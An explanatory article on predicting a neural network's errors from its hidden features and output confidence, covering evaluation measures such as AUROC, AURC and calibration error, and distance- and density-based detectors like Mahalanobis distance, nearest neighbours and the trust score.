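# Predicting a neural network's errors from its hidden layers when labelled data is scarce

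## What failure prediction is and how it is scored

Failure prediction is the task of scoring each of a machine-learning model's answers so that wrong answers rank below right ones. The score helps people decide what to do with an answer but doesn't change it. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) mentions that, when the score is low, a hospital might pass a diagnosis to a doctor and a car might fall back on another sensor. The task is also called misclassification detection, ordinal ranking or, where the system may decline to answer, selective classification. As early as 1957, C. K. Chow studied character recognition systems that could decline some cases.

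The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The network's hidden layers compute many other numbers on the way to that probability, and some of these help predict whether the answer is wrong. Turning them into a score usually requires labelled data, which is often scarce because someone has to check each answer.

### Layers, hidden features and output confidence

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first takes in pixel values, and each later one takes in the numbers that the layer before it produced. The vector of numbers that a layer before the output produces for one input makes up that input's hidden features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write the last such vector as φ(x) for an input x. In ViT-B/16, a common image classifier, it has 768 entries. The output layer multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds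 a constant for each class:

z = Wφ(x) + b

The entries of z are the logits. There is one per class, so a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1,000 of them. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p. That largest value is its output confidence, which most papers call the maximum softmax probability.

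Output confidence would be the best possible score if the softmax values were the true probabilities of each class given the input, a result of Chow's restated in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023). In trained networks the softmax values are not the true probabilities, and the largest of them tends to be high even when the network is wrong. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports that the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped considerably in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

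Rounding can also erase the ranking among a network's most confident answers, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores confidence values very close to 1 as exactly 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on a vision transformer classifying CIFAR-10 images. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one about 95% of the time with 64-bit arithmetic, but only about 86% of the time with 32-bit. Any new method compared with the 32-bit baseline would look better than it is.

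The base model is the neural network whose errors are to be predicted. A detector is any method that turns the base model's internal or output values into a score for how likely an error is. Researchers normally keep the base model frozen, leaving its weights unchanged, so that adding a detector cannot change which answers are right.

Language models fit the same scheme. At each step, a language model is a classifier over its vocabulary, with hidden features at every layer and a softmax at the end. An answer usually takes many steps, so someone has to grade it as a whole, for instance against a reference answer. After grading, each question has a score and a mark of right or wrong, as each photograph does. *STEP* (2026) uses the same statistic as image researchers to rank the answers of language models that are right 60% to 90% of the time. Unlike with an image classifier, researchers must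 also choose which step's hidden features to use and what to use as output confidence when no single softmax value covers the whole answer.

### Error, uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Errors, uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs often occur together, and papers sometimes use one as a proxy for another. An error is a single answer that doesn't match the truth, while uncertainty depends on how far the available information settles the answer. A model can be uncertain and still be right, like a person who correctly guesses a coin toss.

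Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more training does not remove it: a photograph may be so blurred that people disagree about whether it shows a wolf or a husky. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training, as when a classifier has had only three pictures of a species to learn from, and more data would reduce it. A common way to separate them uses several plausible models, such as networks trained separately on the same data, and splits the entropy (a measure of spread) of their averaged prediction:

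entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second represents epistemic uncertainty. If every network gives two classes 50% each, the average prediction is also 50/50 and has one bit of entropy, all of it aleatoric. If half the networks give 100% to one class and the rest give 100% to the other, the average is still 50/50, but the whole bit is epistemic because it comes from disagreement between the networks.

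The arithmetic is sound, but in practice the two estimates usually rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied this split to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates. Using a related decomposition, they estimated that the data alone would account for a correlation of at most 0.45. The overlap does less harm in failure prediction than in other tasks, because both sources of uncertainty cause errors and a good score has to respond to both.

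Unfamiliarity describes how an input relates to the training data. Researchers often measure its opposite, typicality, which is how close an input's hidden features lie to those of training examples. Inputs become unfamiliar through distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it later receives. Jaeger and colleagues sort these shifts by whether the input still belongs to one of the trained classes. Under covariate shift it does, but the image may have noise or blur (corruption), come from another hospital's scanner or another season's satellite pass (domain shift), or show a breed of animal missing from the training photographs (subpopulation shift). Under new-class shift the input belongs to none of the trained classes, so the classifier cannot be right. The new class may be related to the task or come from a different context.

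All of these are out-of-distribution inputs in the broad sense that they come from a different source than the training data, although many papers use the term only for new classes. Jaeger and colleagues use an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears to show how being out-of-distribution differs from being misclassified, and the table adapts their example.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
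|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ape of a breed in the training set, which the classifier labels "ape" | An ape of the same breed, facing away as apes do in many training photographs, which the classifier labels "bear" |
| **Unfamiliar input** | An ape of a breed missing from the training set, which the classifier labels "ape" | A meerkat, which the classifier labels "bear" |

The same four cases occur with language models. A model may get an arithmetic problem wrong even though similar problems were common in its training text, and it may correctly answer a question about a document written after its training ended.

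Out-of-distribution detection separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones (the rows of the table), while failure prediction separates right answers from wrong ones (the columns). Jaeger and colleagues point out that the usual test of an out-of-distribution detector counts it as correct when it accepts the familiar ape labelled "bear" and when it rejects the unfamiliar ape labelled "ape". Both decisions are wrong for failure prediction. A method can do well at one task and fail at the other, as in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, where the method that best detected corrupted images could not tell right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images.

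Papers also differ on what counts as a failure when a test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so two papers can report different scores for the same detector on the same images. Zhu and colleagues restrict failure prediction to classes that the model knows. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) counts every accepted out-of-distribution input as a failure. This is reasonable for a meerkat if the model has no meerkat class, because any label it gives will be wrong. But the same rule also counts a correctly labelled ape as a failure if its breed is new to the model. Jaeger and colleagues count only wrong answers as failures, and leave out errors on familiar inputs when they report results on new classes.

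### Selective prediction and the quality of a ranking

In selective prediction, a system answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of a network with about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the network abstains on the 20% of images where its confidence is lowest, its error rate on the rest falls to about 0.5%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) applies both measures to language models, counting hallucinations (made-up content) as errors.

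Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers most often use AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Suppose a model gives five answers, and the three right ones score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 while the two wrong ones score 0.85 and 0.55. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, all except 0.60 against 0.85, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

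AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all five would not change it. Two rankings can also have the same AUROC even though their mistakes fall in different places. Suppose three right answers (R) and two wrong ones (W) are listed from the highest score down. In both R W R R W and R R W W R, the right answer scores higher in four of the six right-wrong pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. But a user who accepts only the top two answers gets one error from the first order and none from the second.

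A predictor with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a threshold that catches 90% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct answers will flag 140 answers, 95 of them false alarms. *STEP* therefore also reports a precision-based measure that treats errors as the cases to find.

AUROC does not measure the base model's accuracy. This is not a problem while the base model stays frozen, but it can make comparisons misleading when a method changes the base model. Each model then has its own set of errors, and a method that adds easily spotted errors raises its own AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues found a case of the opposite kind on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ConfidNet, a detector built by Corbière and colleagues, had a better AUROC than a method that averages many runs of the network with random parts switched off. But the averaging also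 made the classifier more accurate, and the averaging method ranked higher when both effects were counted.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) takes both into account. To compute it, we accept answers one at a time from the highest score down, record the error rate among the accepted answers at each step, and average those rates. In the five-answer example, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is 0.197. A lower AURC is better. When scores tie, *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orders so that the order of answers in the file doesn't affect the result.

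AURC depends directly on the base model's accuracy. A score that is the same for every input carries no information, but its AURC equals the base model's error rate and so improves as the model gets more accurate. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) introduced a correction called the excess area, or e-AURC, which is the AURC minus the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would give. With the three right answers first, the five error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.13, and the excess is 0.067. For a large test set with error rate r, the perfect area is close to r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

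The e-AURC is not comparable across models of different accuracy, although Shin and Kim use it as their main measure and say that it is. Galil and colleagues give a counterexample with two models that each give every answer the same confidence, one right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Neither model's confidence ranks its answers at all, yet the e-AURC is 0.318 for the first and 0.178 for the second. This problem doesn't affect comparisons of several detectors on one frozen base model, because the area for a perfect ranking is then the same for all of them. A further normalisation helps when comparing across base models. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, divides the e-AURC by the gap between the areas for random and perfect ranking. Both of Galil's models would then score 1. The five-answer example scores about 0.25, a quarter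 of the way from perfect to random.

Such rescaling does not change how heavily AURC weighs the most confident errors. An error ranked first raises the running error rate at every step, so with five answers it adds 0.457 to the AURC. An error ranked last raises the rate only at the final step and adds 0.04. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on CIFAR-10, where AURC gave the better score to a system with lower accuracy and a poorer ranking. The other system made 446 errors, but a handful near the top of its ranking dominated the result. The images behind these errors were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can magnify mistakes in the test set.

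Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. It then depends only on accuracy (a) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

For the five answers this gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The second term comes from the base model's errors and would remain even if the ranking were perfect. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of thirteen methods on five of six datasets. Several of the researchers involved had recommended AURC as the primary measure two years earlier, in the paper by Jaeger and colleagues, so older rankings of detectors deserve some caution.

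Any single number also hides the shape of the curve. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues compared, EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM. But its error rate never fell below 5% at any coverage, while the transformer's stayed below 5% at every coverage under 50%. For a user who needs a fixed accuracy, the coverage at that accuracy is a more useful measure. All these measures also treat every error as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC and e-AURC even when one makes much more serious mistakes.

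### Calibration error

A confidence of 0.8 is calibrated if answers with that confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidences are from this ideal. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

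A model can be well calibrated and still fail to rank its correct predictions above its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right predictions from wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. This gives it a high ECE of 0.4 and a perfect AUROC of 1.0. An investor using model B can avoid every loss by ignoring the predictions scored 0.4. When abstaining is impossible, as with a daily weather forecast, the probabilities themselves matter and calibration is the better test.

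*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always reporting the average success rate, as Model A does, scores at least as well as honest, informative probabilities on every previously known calibration measure. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists this among seven weaknesses of ECE. Two others matter when labels are scarce. Bins with very few answers give unreliable gaps, and the measured ECE of a model of fixed quality falls as the test set grows. Changing only the number of equal bins moves the ECE of the five answers above from 0.17 with five bins to 0.19 with ten and 0.39 with twenty.

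Better calibration can come with worse ranking. Label smoothing, a popular calibration method, replaces all-or-nothing training targets with softened ones. When Zhu and colleagues used it to train a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the network's AUROC for errors fell from 0.91 to 0.82.

Evidence is mixed on whether temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant before the softmax, improves failure prediction. Zhu and colleagues found that it did not, while Galil and colleagues found that it mostly raised AUROC across ImageNet classifiers. Corbière and colleagues had argued that it does not change how inputs are ranked by confidence. This is true with two classes, but with more, dividing the logits changes how much the runner-up classes count, so two inputs can swap places in the ranking.

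Many detectors don't produce a probability. A distance between hidden features can be any positive number, so ECE applies only after distances are converted to probabilities, and fitting that conversion requires its own labelled data. A narrower test suits selective prediction better. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* sets the threshold to meet a target error rate, then measures how far the error rate on test questions is from that target.

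### Three kinds of labelled data

A claim that a detector needs few labels means little unless it specifies the kind of label. Three kinds are in use, and some take more work to obtain than others.

The easiest labels to get are the base model's own training labels, because they already exist. Corbière and colleagues used them to train ConfidNet, which predicts from hidden features the probability that the base model gives to the true class. But a network with high accuracy on its training data makes few or no errors there, as Zhu and colleagues note, so a detector has little to learn from.

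Correctness labels on held-out data record whether the base model was right on inputs not used in its training. Collecting them takes new work, though a grader can mark an answer wrong without supplying the right one. Cattelan and Silva used held-out labels to tune how a classifier's logits are turned into a confidence score. With at most one labelled example per class, this cut a normalised form of AURC by up to 62%. For ImageNet, that can still mean 1,000 labelled images. The number of errors among the labels also matters, since 1,000 answers from a 95%-accurate model contain only about 50 wrong ones.

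Labelled examples from the new distribution are usually the hardest to get, because the shift may not have happened yet when someone builds the detector. These labels may record whether the base model was right on the new inputs, or only that the inputs come from the new source. Even labels that only identify the source can change which method ranks first. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the top method for detecting corrupted images was the only one tuned on corruptions of the same severity as the test, and its lead disappeared when they tested one severity level higher.

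A detector can use more than one kind of label. Shin and Kim's detector stores the hidden features of training images that the base model classified correctly, grouped by class, which requires training labels. It then uses a held-out set with known answers to balance two scores. Shin and Kim test it on shifted image collections, whose labels they use only to compute the results. Computing any detector's AUROC requires correctness labels for the test data, even if the detector learns without labels.

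## Distance from training examples in feature space

A detector can use the base model's training data even without correctness labels. Typicality scores do this on the assumption that a network does best on inputs similar to its training examples, and that an input with unusual features is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer.

To build a typicality score, one runs the training set through the frozen base model and stores the hidden features from one layer, then either keeps all the stored vectors or fits a probability density to them. The score for a new input is based on how far its features lie from the stored ones, or on how low the density is at that point. Some versions use the training labels to group the vectors by class, but the basic method needs no record of the base model's mistakes.

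### Gaussian, mixture and kernel densities

The best-known typicality score treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class k. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to class k is

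dₖ(x)² = (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

and the input's score is minus the smallest of these values over all classes.

Because Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance, the same displacement adds less distance in directions where the features vary more. For example, a class might be centred at (0, 0) and have two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, so the first point is one standard deviation from the centre, which is typical of the class, and the second is four standard deviations away.

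Sharing one covariance matrix across classes keeps the number of examples needed manageable. With the 768 features of ViT-B/16, a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. If each class had its own matrix, all of these entries would have to be estimated from that class's examples alone.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to the softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. When the squared distance is expanded, the term φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and only terms linear in φ(x) remain. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, so an input far from every class can get a poor Mahalanobis score even when its output confidence is high.

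A softmax output layer does not force the features to be Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard normality test on each class's features, which failed it. The Gaussian approximation can still be useful. Lee and colleagues matched the accuracy of the softmax on three image datasets by assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance.

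Lee and colleagues' main test was out-of-distribution detection. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they measured how well each score separated ordinary test images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). Output confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 and the plain Mahalanobis score had 0.94. Adjusting each input's pixels slightly to improve its score and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers raised this to 0.99. The weighted sum reintroduces the need for labels, because they set the weights by training a small classifier on validation samples, although they report that the method also works when tuned on training data alone.

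A single Gaussian may fit a class badly. Photographs of apes from the front and from behind might form two separate clusters, with few examples near their common mean. A mixture density gives each class several Gaussians, each with its own weight:

p(z | k) = Σₘ πₖₘ N(z; μₖₘ, Σₖₘ)

A kernel density goes further and places a small bump K on every one of the n stored vectors:

p(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(z − zᵢ)

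Kernel density estimation makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but the result depends on the width of the kernel placed on each training example. Densities are hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions, where even a large training set leaves most of the space empty. Researchers therefore often compress the features first, for instance with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.

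### Nearest neighbours and the trust score

A detector can also use the stored vectors directly, without estimating a density. Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and score an input by the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour in the CIFAR-10 training set (the 200th for CIFAR-100). They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, so they need no unfamiliar images to choose it. Other detectors apply nearest-neighbour distance only to the feature residual, the part of the features with little or no effect on the logits.

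At that threshold, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance and 58% for output confidence. These averages cover five image collections, and results varied widely between them. Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted only 9% of house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of the scenes in a collection called Places365, compared with 48% for nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour average fell to 11% when Sun and colleagues changed the features by retraining the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together.

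Distance to the nearest class does not depend on where the other classes are, which matters for predicting failures. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), with variance 1 in every direction. The points (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are both 2 units from the nearest centre, so they get the same Mahalanobis score. But (2, 0) is equally likely to belong to either class, while the chance that (−2, 0) belongs to the second class is about one in nine million.

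The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, takes this into account by comparing two distances:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

If distances are measured from the class centres, the point (2, 0) scores 2/2 = 1. The point (−2, 0) scores 6/2 = 3 if the classifier assigns it to the first class and 2/6 ≈ 0.33 if to the second. A low score suggests that the prediction disagrees with the nearby training examples.

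Jiang and colleagues normally measure the distance to each class's nearest training example instead of to its centre. They first discard the fraction of each class's examples that are farthest from their 10th nearest neighbour in the class, because a stray or mislabelled example could otherwise make the wrong class look close. The score uses training labels but no correctness labels. Unlike the other scores here, it doesn't reflect how unfamiliar an input is overall, because distances of 200 and 600 give the same ratio as 2 and 6.

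Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the classes are well enough separated, a high trust score means that the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible given the true probabilities, and a low score means that it probably disagrees. Both classifiers may still be wrong about a photograph too blurred for anyone to identify, and Jiang and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee the detection of misclassified inputs. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses the same guarantee to argue that, when the trust score is high, the classifier probably ranks the true class near the top.

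The theory also indicates how much training data the method might need. Jiang and colleagues bound the error in locating the dense region of a class, and one term of the bound shrinks as n^(−1/(2D)) for n examples in D dimensions. Halving this term requires 16 times as many examples in two dimensions and about a million times as many in ten. But if the features lie near a surface of lower dimension, that dimension replaces D. In experiments, the trust score identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did when the number of features was low or moderate. It performed less well with high-dimensional features, and features from later layers of a deep network generally worked better than those from earlier layers.

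### Surprise and entropy at different layers

Most work on typicality tested whether scores could pick out images from outside the training distribution. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations* (Postels, Blum and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of whether feature density also tracks a model's errors. Mandelbaum and Weinshall had earlier fitted a kernel density to hidden features, but they used an extra training loss to shape those features. Postels and colleagues wanted a method that would work on an ordinary, already trained network.

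They fit a mixture of five Gaussians to the hidden features z of each class. The classes here are the labels ŷ that the network itself predicts on the training set, so the density needs no human labels beyond those that trained the network. Counting the predictions gives the frequency p(ŷ) of each label. From these they compute two quantities for a new input:

surprise = −log p(z), where p(z) = Σ p(z | ŷ) p(ŷ)

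entropy = −Σ p(ŷ | z) log p(ŷ | z), where p(ŷ | z) = p(z | ŷ) p(ŷ) / p(z)

Surprise, a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, measures how unusual the features are, while entropy, a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty, measures how uncertain the label is given those features. For example, if two labels are equally common and the density at z is 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second, then p(z) is 0.05 and the surprise is 4.3 bits. The label probabilities are 80% and 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If both densities were a thousand times lower, the surprise would rise to 14.3 bits but the entropy would not change.

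The choice of layer affects both quantities. Each layer computes its features from those of the layer before, so it can lose information about the input but cannot add any. Postels and colleagues express this as an inequality between entropies:

H(x) ≥ H(z₀) ≥ H(z₁) ≥ …

They infer that deeper layers, which have discarded more detail, should flag fewer inputs as unfamiliar. The inequality holds for discrete values, but their proof also applies it to differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous values, where it can fail. For example, a layer that doubles every feature loses no information, yet it raises the differential entropy by one bit per dimension. Their claim about depth therefore rests on their experiments.

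The experiments used handwritten digits rotated in steps of 20 degrees and house numbers with increasing noise. Densities from shallow layers flagged the altered images sooner than densities from deep layers, which behaved much like an ensemble of ten separately trained networks but required only one network. The table gives AUROCs for separating ordinary test images from unfamiliar ones. MNIST contains handwritten digits and FashionMNIST contains clothing.

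| Training images | Unfamiliar images | First layer | Middle layer | Deepest layer tested | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.975 | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| House numbers | House numbers turned 90° | 0.615 | 0.689 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.042 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |

The pattern has exceptions. The first layers of an image network respond to small local details, which change little when the whole image is rotated, so they mostly failed to detect the rotated house numbers. The first layer did even worse in the last row, where an AUROC of 0.042 means that it rated a house number as more typical than a CIFAR-10 image in about 96% of pairs, even though the network had trained on CIFAR-10. The deepest layer did much better, but in this network that layer consists of the ten logits,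 so the improvement did not come from a density over hidden features alone. Because no single layer works for every kind of unfamiliar input, some later detectors fit a density at each layer and take a vote across layers.

None of these AUROCs measures how well a method predicts errors. Postels and colleagues tested this in a supplementary experiment, using a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. Softmax entropy, which measures how spread out the output probabilities are, separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.94. The entropy computed from hidden features reached 0.92, and surprise reached 0.70. Surprise did best of the three at finding strange objects on the road when the threshold was set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels. It wrongly flagged 24% of the ordinary pixels, compared with 45% for softmax entropy and 100% for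 the feature-based entropy. On another measure of the same task, surprise did far worse than a method that averages repeated runs of the network with random parts switched off.

### Feature collapse and constrained training

Typicality scores work only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, which ordinary training does not ensure. A network trained to distinguish red apples from green ones can succeed by using colour alone, and it may then give a red ball almost the same features as a red apple, a problem called feature collapse. If the features coincide, no distance or density computed from them can distinguish the two inputs.

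One remedy is to train the network so that distances between features reflect distances between inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart in feature space, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) describes two common ways to impose such bounds. The first, a gradient penalty, adds a term to the training loss that grows when the network responds too strongly or too weakly to small changes in its input. This takes a lot of computation, because training has to compute the gradient with respect to the input and then differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights.

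Spectral normalisation takes less computation. It rescales each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It suits residual networks, whose layers add a correction g(x) to their input. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c below 1, the layer multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, one layer can at most halve a distance, but ten could shrink it to about a thousandth.

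Both remedies change how the base model learns, so they cannot help with a model that is already trained and frozen. They also rely on a distance between inputs, usually between their pixel values, which is a poor guide to how similar two photographs look. Another remedy makes the features retain more information by adding a second network to reconstruct the input from them. Postels and colleagues (2020) found that this improved the detection of unfamiliar images without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But different weights on the reconstruction task gave quite different scores near the training data while leaving accuracy the same, so the best weight couldn't be chosen by comparing accuracy.

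Postels and colleagues (2021) tested whether constrained training improves failure prediction. DDU and MIR both use a Gaussian density for each class, DDU with spectral normalisation and MIR with reconstruction. SNGP also uses spectral normalisation, but it replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, and takes its score from the resulting prediction. The table shows AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones. The first two columns use image collections with added noise, blur and similar damage, the third uses street scenes damaged in the same way, and the last uses scenes from a driving simulator with varying weather and time of day.

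| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

The two density scores did worse than softmax entropy in every setting except CIFAR-10, where MIR did slightly better. In the driving simulator, DDU did worse than guessing. SNGP beat softmax entropy in three of the four settings and nearly tied in the fourth. Postels and colleagues attribute the difference to SNGP's use of the network's prediction, which the density scores ignore. They argue that a position in feature space contains information about whether the prediction is correct, but mixed with much that is irrelevant. Stronger constraints did not reliably improve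 the ranking of errors. In a separate test on rotated digits, only MIR clearly improved as its constraint became stronger.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

These results support the main objection to typicality scores, that a network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, like the apes in the earlier example. How much this makes the scores worse at predicting errors depends on where the errors come from.

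The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues included Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, at the time a leading method for out-of-distribution detection. Its AURC was worse than that of output confidence in all twelve tests where the images belonged to known classes: six ordinary test sets, four with unfamiliar subtypes of a class and two with corrupted images. The gap was often large. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the AURC was 0.188 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.086 for output confidence. On unfamiliar subtypes of CIFAR-100 classes, it was 0.158 and 0.070. Mahalanobis distance did better than output confidence in most of the tests with new classes. It should do well there, because the unfamiliar images are almost the same ones that the network gets wrong.

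Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found the same division in a newer benchmark with more methods, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They compared 22 scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, using four collections of small images, and grouped the scores that were statistically tied for first place. For both networks, scores computed from output probabilities dominated at predicting failures on ordinary test images. Feature-based scores became more competitive as the new images grew less like the training set. On the convolutional network, the leading scores for slightly unfamiliar images used logits, and several scores based on the geometry of the features joined them as the images became less familiar. On the transformer, the leading scores for unfamiliar images included some that measure how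 badly a compressed version of the features reconstructs the original.

Improving the distance measure did little to change this. Scaling the features to a common length before computing the Mahalanobis distance helped in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% on the transformer, but the improved score was rarely in the leading group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to choose a detector in advance from eight measurements of how tightly the training features cluster and how they line up with the output weights. A rule fitted to one convolutional network chose well for another, even without examples of the new images. But on fine-tuned transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models, its shortlist did about as well as a random one of the same length.

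Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) compared two typicality scores for detecting when these models fail a task. They ran 6,000 simulated attempts at tasks in which they had moved the objects, altered the surroundings or changed the objects' appearance. They fitted both scores to hidden features from 50 successful runs per group of tasks. The first score was the distance to the nearest cluster of these stored features. For the second, they trained a small network to imitate a fixed random network on the stored features, then used its error on new features as the score. This error tends to be larger for unfamiliar features.

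The average AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones was 0.625 for the cluster distance and 0.736 for the imitation error. Lee and Har's own method, which makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the planned movements disagree, reached 0.866. The typicality scores also varied widely between groups of tasks. The cluster distance ranged from 0.948 in one group to 0.362 in another, where failed runs tended to look more typical than successful ones. Lee and Har suggest that successful runs may also move away from the stored features when the scene changes. This explanation fits the results, but they did not measure it separately.

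Their experiment on a real robot gave the opposite result. The robot had learned to put a green cup in a box, and the test used a black cup. Over 50 runs, 20 of them failures, the imitation error had the best AUROC, 0.948, compared with 0.862 for the weight changes. It also needed only successful runs, whereas Lee and Har used ten failures to choose the size of the weight changes. They suggest that novelty and failure are more closely related when there is only one task in a fixed setting. With so few runs, the size of the difference is uncertain.

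Supporters of feature density can reply that far-off inputs are only part of the problem, and that density may still track accuracy close to the training data. Postels and colleagues took this position in 2020. They argued that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should rise only for unfamiliar inputs on which the model does worse, and they tested this on rotated digits and noisy images of house numbers. As the alterations grew, accuracy fell and the deeper layers' features became less likely under the density estimate, in much the same way as an ensemble's uncertainty rose.

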